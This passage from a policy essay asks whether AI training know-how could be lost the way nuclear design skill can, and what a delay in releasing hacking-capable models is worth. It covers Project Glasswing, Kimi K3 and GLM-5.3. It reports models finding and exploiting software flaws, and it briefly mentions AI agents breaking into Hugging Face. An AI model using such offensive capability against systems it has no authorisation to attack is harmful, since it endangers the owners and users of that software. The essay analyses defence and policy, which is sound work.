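The barrier lasts much longer where an ability is useful only if it is better than other people's. A trading program makes money by being quicker or cleverer than the programs it trades against, so last year's best one is worth very little even if it is free. Lawsuits are similar, and so is much hacking when the defenders have a newer model than the attacker. In these cases falling costs don't help the follower, because they help the leader just as much.

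Computing power also limits how much a company can use a model. A company with Kimi K3's weights and 16 chips can run the model, but not a million copies of it at once. AI research increasingly depends on such large-scale use. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about once a month. If such agents speed up research, the laboratories with the most chips will also find better methods fastest, and a tenfold gap in computing power would then mean a lead of more than seven months.

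## Whether knowledge of a technique can be lost again

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in detail that the world could in effect uninvent nuclear weapons if it stopped designing and building them for long enough. Most people who write about nuclear weapons assume this is impossible. If the argument, reprinted as a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), holds for bombs, it might also hold for other techniques that people learn by doing, including training AI models.

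### The argument for uninvention

MacKenzie and Spinardi distinguish explicit from tacit knowledge. People can put explicit knowledge into words, diagrams or computer files, and once enough copies exist, only a social catastrophe could destroy it. Tacit knowledge passes from person to person through practice. Most people can ride a bicycle but could not write instructions that would be enough for a beginner to ride one. If the last people with such a skill stop practising and train no successors, the skill is lost. Anyone who wants it back has to work it out again, which may be no easier than it was the first time, because no sufficient instructions exist.

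If designing a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge, a state could have all the old drawings and reports and still have to reinvent the bomb after a gap in design work of perhaps two generations. MacKenzie and Spinardi did not predict such a gap or discuss whether it would be desirable. They thought the effort of reinvention would make disarmament more stable by giving inspectors time to notice a state that was starting again.

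Their evidence begins with the first atomic bomb. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory called for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. The physics had been largely in place from the start, and most of the extra work went into engineering problems that nobody had expected to be hard.

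MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. By the 1980s designers had programs of up to a million lines to simulate an explosion, but they said they still relied on judgement to know when to trust the results. They counted a prediction within 25% of the measured explosive power as "pretty good". A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put everything into a secret textbook and found that he couldn't. Two interviewees estimated that the country had between 50 and 70 good designers in the late 1980s.

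Such judgement had already weakened during a pause in testing. The United States voluntarily stopped nuclear tests for about three years from 1958, and some senior staff left. Those who stayed, especially the younger ones, came to believe their calculations. A test after the pause showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons.

The rest of the evidence comes from the histories of other countries' programmes. These later programmes were slower than the American one, though they should have been quicker if drawings and textbooks were enough.

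| Country | Start of programme | First test | Years | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen description of the American bomb |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Over 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Very little, though the Soviet Union helped with plants and training |

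Someone asked Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, why he needed as many as 70 people when he had a description of a working bomb. He ended up needing many times that number, and later said his team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. The British veterans of Los Alamos wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work". In 1944 they had planned a research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. American officials said China later gave Pakistan a proven design, and that Pakistan's engineers still took several years to master one part of it.

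Iraq's nuclear weapons programme began in the mid-1970s. Its staff searched the published literature thoroughly and bought modern computers, software and precision machines from Western companies. By the Gulf War of 1991 Iraq still had no bomb. An Israeli air raid had destroyed its route to plutonium in 1981, but inspectors also found that the programme lacked skilled people.

### A material that had to be made again

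The United States later had to recover some of its own know-how. Its W76 warhead contains a secret material code-named Fogbank, which a plant in Tennessee made until about the end of the 1980s. The plant then closed, and workers dismantled nearly all of it. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, decided to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, reported in 2009 that NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

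The NNSA built a new plant, which opened about a year late. In March 2007 the agency found problems in its latest batches, and an emergency effort failed to fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready while it waited.

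The NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything about Fogbank. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that it still had the recipe but had to rebuild the capacity to use it, and that the loss of experienced staff had "complicated the task". But according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, Los Alamos, the agency's own weapons laboratory, wrote in a journal that the agency had lost almost all its institutional knowledge of the material.

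On either account, a break of about ten years, much shorter than two generations, was enough to lose the skilled workforce. But the NNSA recovered the skill. It had planned on two years of practice in the new plant, and it was making good Fogbank by spring 2008, roughly two years after the plant opened. The $69 million was about 2% of the refurbishment programme's estimated cost, and GAO attributed much of the delay to the plant's late construction. Fogbank shows that know-how can be lost quickly, and that an organisation with money, some records and a small surviving pilot plant can recover it.

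### How far the nuclear evidence goes

MacKenzie and Spinardi list most of the objections themselves. The years in the table include the time spent making the plutonium or uranium, which took far more people and money than the design did, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. Later programmes were also poorer than the American one, and some had less political support. Every foreign programme's first test seems to have worked, which counts against the theory that the skill is hard to acquire. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs took less time than it did.

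Many of the designers also had a motive to say that their work depends on judgement only tests can train, because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing and this claim makes a ban look more dangerous. Colleagues who favoured a ban agreed with the claim, however. A more serious difficulty is that the interviewees worked on compact, finely tuned weapons, and MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out that a crude one would need much less skill.

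They also concede that some of what a reinventor needs would survive a halt. People would still know that a bomb is possible and which broad approaches had worked. Civilian nuclear power and conventional explosives would keep related skills alive. A gap in practice would prevent reinvention only if nuclear materials were strictly controlled and governments no longer wanted the weapons.

I think the evidence supports a narrower claim that documents alone do not enable a newcomer to build what they describe, and that this delays organisations by years.

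### What copies exactly and what does not

Much of what made the bomb hard to copy has no counterpart in AI. Weapons makers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that even complete specifications left something to the workers' common knowledge, and that two batches of a material were never quite the same. A copy of a model's weights is identical to the original, and running it takes none of the skill needed to train it. Weights also don't corrode or change with age. Unlike a drawing of a bomb, training code is a complete set of instructions for a machine.

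AI know-how is also spread much more widely than knowledge of how to design nuclear weapons. A few dozen American bomb designers worked in two secure laboratories, while by 2026 well over a dozen organizations in several countries were training large models. Some of them write down nearly everything. The Allen Institute published its full recipe for Olmo 3, and Meta published the logbook from its replication of GPT-3, including the hardware failures.

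Software also depends on tacit knowledge, however. Microsoft (2016), in a magazine article for programmers, compared Fogbank with software projects, where the people who know why the code looks as it does move on once work stops, and the documentation never covers everything they knew. In AI, the missing knowledge is often the reason for a choice. A newcomer can't learn from a published learning rate which other rates failed, or what to change when a run on a different cluster of chips goes wrong.

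Researchers who move between laboratories seem to take much of this knowledge with them. Former OpenAI staff, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021, and in 2024 its model was the first to displace GPT-4 from the top of Chatbot Arena. Three researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French company Mistral in the spring of 2023. That September, Mistral released its first model and reported that it beat a Meta model nearly twice its size. Both companies also had money and chips, so skill was not the only reason for their speed.

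Meta's difficulties in 2025 also suggest that papers leave out some of the know-how. It had chips, long experience and everything its rivals had published, but its Llama 4 models disappointed many users that April, and it postponed the largest of them. It spent the summer hiring researchers from OpenAI, Google and other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He was losing people and may have exaggerated, but a company would be unlikely to pay large sums for know-how it could get from papers.

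Such skill gets easier to replace with time, though. In April 2025 OpenAI released a recorded conversation with members of the team behind GPT-4.5, a very large model that had taken hundreds of people to train. One of them guessed that retraining the older GPT-4 would take between five and ten people. Two years of better software and practice presumably explain why so few would be needed. A halt would therefore most endanger the newest know-how about training at the largest scale, which few people have and nobody has yet built into tools.

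### AI agents as a source of missing know-how

If AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) could supply what a paper leaves out, a technique could survive without practitioners. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested this by asking agents to rebuild the experiments in 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference without looking at the original code. With help from the papers' own researchers, they divided the work into 8,316 small pass-or-fail requirements, weighted by importance.

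The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, met 21.0% of the requirements on average. On three of the papers, people with or working towards doctorates scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. When Starace and colleagues graded only whether the code looked right, without running it, o1 scored 43.4% across all the papers. So the agents were better at writing plausible code than at getting an experiment to work. Starace and colleagues also had to add clarifications from the original researchers to each paper, which suggests that even papers the conference had selected for special presentation left out details needed to replicate them.

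Those models are long out of date, but the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (September 2026) found no later results on PaperBench. A newer test, *RECLAIM* (2026), sorts papers by how much their researchers released.

| What the researchers released | Papers reproduced by the strongest agent overall |
|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 27% |
| No code | 12% |

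The agent in the table used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Another, using Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, did best on papers without code, at 15%. These percentages count reproduced papers, whereas PaperBench gave credit for partial work, so 12% in 2026 does not show a decline from 21% in 2025. The three groups also contain different papers, and some of the drop may come from harder experiments. Stronger models than DeepSeek-V4-Flash were on sale by September 2026, so these figures probably understate what the best agents could do. Even so, agents that had code, data and weights failed on most papers.

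Agents do much better when a program can score every attempt than they do on open questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) lists a contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible, in which the company Prime Intellect reported that agents beat its human baseline. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a six-day study of open questions, in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 got the same starting point as two human teams preparing conference papers. The agent did a lot of engineering, but experts rejected both of its papers because neither made real progress.

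*RECLAIM* notes that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI increasingly let agents run experiments but decide for themselves which results to trust. The bomb designers divided the work in about the same way, leaving the calculations to programs and judging for themselves when to believe the results.

### Working back from a partial disclosure

Agents are already good at some kinds of reconstruction. When the developers of an open-source program fix a security flaw, the corrected code is often public before the update reaches users, and a skilled reader can work back from the correction to the flaw. Few people used to have that skill, which gave users some protection. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the shortage of such expertise was largely no longer an obstacle, and Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported in June that the work could now take only hours.

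That model was closed, but the open model GLM-5.3 did the same for six releases of Firefox in Epoch AI's October test.

Trained neural networks weaken the uninvention argument more than any published recipe does. MacKenzie and Spinardi called tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines. That was fair in 1995, when programmers commonly wrote a machine's knowledge down as rules. A neural network learns from examples, so nobody has to put the skill into words. Once the skill is in the weights, copying the file copies it exactly, and it no longer depends on anyone practising it. MacKenzie and Spinardi allowed for something like this when they wrote that the boundary of tacit knowledge shifts as machines take over skills.

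A model can learn a skill this way only if it has enough examples or a way to score its own attempts. Public code contains many corrected flaws. Records of very large training runs, especially failed ones, mostly stay inside a few companies, so a downloaded model probably knows much less about such runs.

### What a halt would have to include

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes a nuclear weapons complex as a network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions, and argues that lasting disarmament requires dismantling all four. A halt meant to make AI knowledge decay would have to do the same to their counterparts in AI.

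Stopping only the largest training runs would let the newest skills fade, perhaps within a decade if Fogbank is a guide. Suppose 1,000 people know how to manage such runs, and each year 10% of them retire or move to other work without training a successor. About 350 would be left after ten years, and about 120 after 20. This estimate leaves out people who could come back and the skills that those who stay would lose without practice.

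Smaller projects would preserve most of the remaining knowledge. The Berkeley group that reproduced one effect of R1's training for less than $30 used the same basic methods as the large laboratories. People also learn these methods in university courses and in ordinary jobs in advertising, translation and weather forecasting, much as nuclear power stations maintain skills that a bomb programme could use. For people to forget the basic methods, governments would have to stop this work too, for a generation or more, and persuade people that it was not worth resuming in secret.

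Anyone who wanted AI techniques to be forgotten would also have to deal with existing models. Someone restarting the work in 2060 could ask an old open-weight model to explain the methods, write the code and help find mistakes. The model would be out of date and weak on the largest training runs, but retired bomb designers have left behind nothing comparable. It would still need a working computer. Chip-making depends heavily on tacit skill and a few factories, so it is the part of AI most like Fogbank, the warhead material that the United States had to relearn how to make. But losing that skill would also end the supply of chips for telephones, cars and hospitals.

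## What a delay of a few months is worth

Governments and companies can sometimes slow the spread of an AI capability, though they probably cannot erase the knowledge of how to build AI. How much harm a delay prevents depends mostly on what defenders do in the meantime.

### How a head start works

If a developer finds that its new model is dangerously good at something, it can let only chosen defenders use it at first. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls this "differential access". It suits software security especially well because a model that could find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner, who can fix it.

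Suppose a restricted model finds 3,000 serious flaws in its first days. Programmers can fix 100 a month, and users take two months to install a fix. If attackers get an equally good model after five months, only the fixes from the first three months will have reached users, which closes 300 flaws and leaves 2,700 open. In general, if programmers fix r flaws a month, users take d months to install the fixes and attackers catch up after D months, the number closed in time is

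r × (D − d)

or zero if D is shorter than d. In this example each extra month of delay closes another 100 flaws, but a delay of two months closes none. Doubling the speed of repairs to 200 a month would close 600 in five months, as many as an eight-month delay would allow at the old speed. Defenders also tend to start with the worst flaws, so the first few hundred fixes matter more than their number suggests.

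A delay is worth something even if defenders do nothing with it. If criminals with the model would steal $50 million a month, keeping it from them for five months prevents $250 million in theft. But the thefts then start at the same rate they would have without the delay, and a disaster that can happen only once is only postponed.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and such abilities would soon spread to developers who might be less careful. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software.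 It offered them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

By then the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In FFmpeg, a widely used video program, it found a flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers had fixed both before the announcement.

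By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

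Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, than at Mozilla and Cloudflare, which employ people to repair their code. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself, and its *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) gives the results as of 22 May for flaws in the two highest classes.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
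| People had checked | 1,752 |
| Checkers confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Checkers confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had fixed | 75 |

Some of the 530 went to maintainers unchecked, at the maintainers' request. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly. Anthropic expected more fixes soon, because people who find flaws customarily give maintainers 90 days before publishing them. But it conceded that its reports were adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers.

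*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a commentary from late summer, reviews Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months into the project. Of 26,153 findings of all severities, Anthropic had reported fewer than 10% to maintainers, and the ledger listed 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. Of the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model put 91.5% in the two highest severity classes and the maintainers put 51.3% there. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but the figures come from Anthropic.

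In May Anthropic estimated that its scans of open-source software would prove to have found nearly 3,900 real flaws of high or critical severity. At 421 fixes in five months, maintainers would need more than three and a half years to fix them all, even if they fixed nothing else. The pace may well pick up, but fixing flaws was clearly now slower than finding them.

### How big the advantage was

The value of a head start also depends on how much better the restricted model is than what attackers already have. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, so the good evidence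 of a jump is for that skill.

The evidence about finding flaws is weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 well-known organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given out up to $100 million of free use, and more searching with any good model finds more flaws. The start-up AISLE said that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model did better than earlier tools.

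Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Garrity's comparison with the maintainers' ratings casts some doubt on the improvement in judgement. Britain's AISI called the model a step up in hacking, but Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that AISI's tests could not show whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

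If earlier models could find many of the same flaws, attackers could use those models to find them too. In that case, restricting Mythos Preview protected the affected programs less than Anthropic's announcement implied, and repairing them was more urgent.

### When the open models arrived

On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months. Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It also wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it began selling Claude Fable 5 with filters meant to block misuse.

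On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would withhold the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards and let selected security partners use the model. By early September, just under five months after Project Glasswing began, anyone could download the weights. Anthropic's researchers wrote that month that models similar to Mythos Preview had arrived, although GLM-5.3 completed fewer attacks than Mythos Preview in tests.

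*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary delay with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies require organizations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. In October Anthropic replaced its Glasswing partner list with three levels of access that security teams can apply for. Z.ai's two-week delay was about as long as maintainers needed to fix one serious flaw, not counting the time users needed to install the fix.

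Waiting also puts a developer at a disadvantage. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that American laboratories often test for months before a release, while Chinese ones use that time to keep improving their models. If laboratories come to rely on user data to improve their models, faster releases could help the Chinese ones even more.

### The quarrel over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to post the weights by 27 July. During those 11 days, Washington argued about a release it had no direct way to stop. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes one camp that wanted to keep Chinese models out of American infrastructure and another, including many software engineers who used the models, that warned of the downsides.

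The main security argument for restriction was misuse. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 before the weights came out and judged that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tests of writing attacks, it never took full control of the target program, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. K3 was therefore much weaker at hacking than the leading closed models, but stronger than GLM-5.2, the best open model until then. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, quoted by The Next Web, thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" at all.

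Other arguments were about China rather than open weights. Critics worried about censorship and about sensitive data reaching Beijing. Lawfare is more concerned with which countries' models everyone else ends up building on. Seven senators urged the Commerce Department to scrutinize Chinese models, citing the multibillion-dollar programme to remove Huawei's equipment from American networks.

The other camp had practical reasons to want the weights. A company that runs a model on its own machines keeps its data to itself, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* gives this and low cost as reasons why American companies increasingly use Chinese models. The worry about data therefore applies much less to a downloaded copy than to Moonshot's own online service. Researchers also need weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's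 own.

Competition was the other main theme. The investor Bill Gurley argued that licensing open models as a danger went against free-market principles, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price. The Week's *China’s ‘open-weight’ models might be the future* quotes Suhail Doshi, founder of an AI start-up, who said regulation would be "great for Anthropic", because everyone would have to buy from it. All three had money at stake (Nvidia, for example, sells chips to whoever runs the models), as did Anthropic on the other side.

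A coalition of 200 smaller technology companies told the administration that restricting open models "wouldn't stop their proliferation" but would weaken American start-ups. The coalition was right as far as hacking is concerned, because a criminal abroad can download K3 regardless of American law. A ban would mostly bind people who obey it, including defenders. Only Moonshot or the Chinese government could have prevented the misuse, by withholding the weights. A ban on American use could still reduce dependence on a Chinese supplier.

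*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (Just Security, 2026) proposes requiring every AI model, American or Chinese, open or closed, to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control before companies can offer it in the United States. The rule would treat Moonshot like other developers and might persuade it to add safeguards, but it would not cover copies that people download and run privately.

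### What Hugging Face's defence showed

In the same week, Hugging Face used open models, including China's GLM-5.2, to help fend off OpenAI's agents, which gave defenders of open weights their best example. The attacking models belonged to a closed laboratory, so a ban on Chinese open models would not have prevented the break-in and could have deprived Hugging Face of one of its defenses.

That is a good argument against a ban on use, but a weaker one for Clem Delangue's general claim that systems which stop one attack can stop millions. Hugging Face is an AI company with staff who could use a model during an attack, and even so, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the defence took real effort. Most hospitals have no such staff and would have to buy help from a security company, which could use an open model or register for a closed one. Papadatos's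 reply that ransomware gangs adapt faster than hospitals is about defenders like these.

### What Washington decided

*The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 20 July 2026) reported signs that the administration could ban the most advanced Chinese models. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have cut off American users without a licence. Officials had also considered letting American firms host Chinese models only if the firms guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach.

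On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". By 24 July, according to Notebookcheck, Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, was explicitly defending open models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) interpreted the administration's comments as a wish to preserve open development while staying hard on China. The administration was now objecting to how Moonshot had trained K3, rather than to its release for anyone to download.

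Zhou found no Entity List action as of mid-October. Congress was working on bans that would apply only to government agencies. In November three people told Reuters that the administration was considering a rule requiring American companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Officials hoped to discourage such use without a ban, and it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

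The US government did act on computing power. On 16 November it ordered overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify their end users, and it required more licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). These measures may slow the next Chinese model, but they do not affect K3.

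The White House also has a voluntary scheme, described in CEPA's *AI Confusion*, under which laboratories give the authorities access to new models 30 days before release. The Next Web reported that the scheme did not cover open models, so it gives the government no early access to the models that developers cannot correct after release.

### Whether Chinese developers are closing their models

The Chinese government has also considered restricting overseas access. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed this with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. On 17 July, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) warned against reading too much into that remark, because the same speech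 called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster thought the government had not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover the transfer of a model but not foreigners' use of it through an API (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026).

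The draft rules may turn out to be less strict than they sound. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account of China's state broadcaster, gave the official side in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* ("What the 'Chinese AI ban' is about"). It said the rules would cover models that met criteria such as training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 2 trillion weights or a place among the world's ten most capable. But open releases would get a nearly automatic licence, and the rules would not cover technology already public through open release or academic papers. DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and gone ahead with open releases.

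Less than three weeks after the proposal, Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion of them, well above the size limit. The draft's effect on a successor to GLM-5.3 is harder to predict, because the draft is lenient on open releases but strict on the discovery of software flaws.

Lambert and Brand noted in *Open models recap* in July that Alibaba had promised to release the weights of its next big Qwen model, a change from its recent practice, while MiniMax had made its licences more and more restrictive. Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's decision to cut hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training suggest that Chinese developers have become more careful about hacking, but they were still publishing their strongest models in November.

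### When waiting does not help

Anthropic's head start worked best for companies that could repair their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic began offering a tool based on its publicly available models, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix over 2,100 flaws in their own software. By about the same date, open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. The two groups of flaws differ in severity, but Anthropic attributes much of the difference in fixes to maintainers being volunteers and to slow disclosure.

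Most defenders had no access. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even 200,000 would be a thousand times the roughly 200 organizations in the programme. The American government widened the gap by barring allies from Mythos and Fable 5, but later reversed the decision.

A software owner can patch a flaw in weeks, but nobody can make a population immune to a new virus that fast. Regulators authorized the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed unusually quickly, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. A five-month delay would help against a biological weapon only if governments used it for other measures, such as screening DNA orders. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did.

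Secrecy can also waste the time it is meant to provide. For flaws that maintainers had not yet fixed, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that will later prove what the company knew in April. This hides the details from attackers, which is sensible while a fix is on its way. But it protects nobody if Anthropic has not told the maintainers either, and in late summer it had not yet told them about more than 90% of the findings. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, and an attacker could also have found those flaws independently.

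In a June comment, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) objected that Anthropic asked the public to trust its figures without releasing details. Unless outsiders can see which programs are affected, they cannot decide whether to stop using one, disconnect it or watch it more closely. Owners can act on a warning without details only if a remedy already exists, as post-quantum methods did when the two laboratories announced their discoveries in cryptography.
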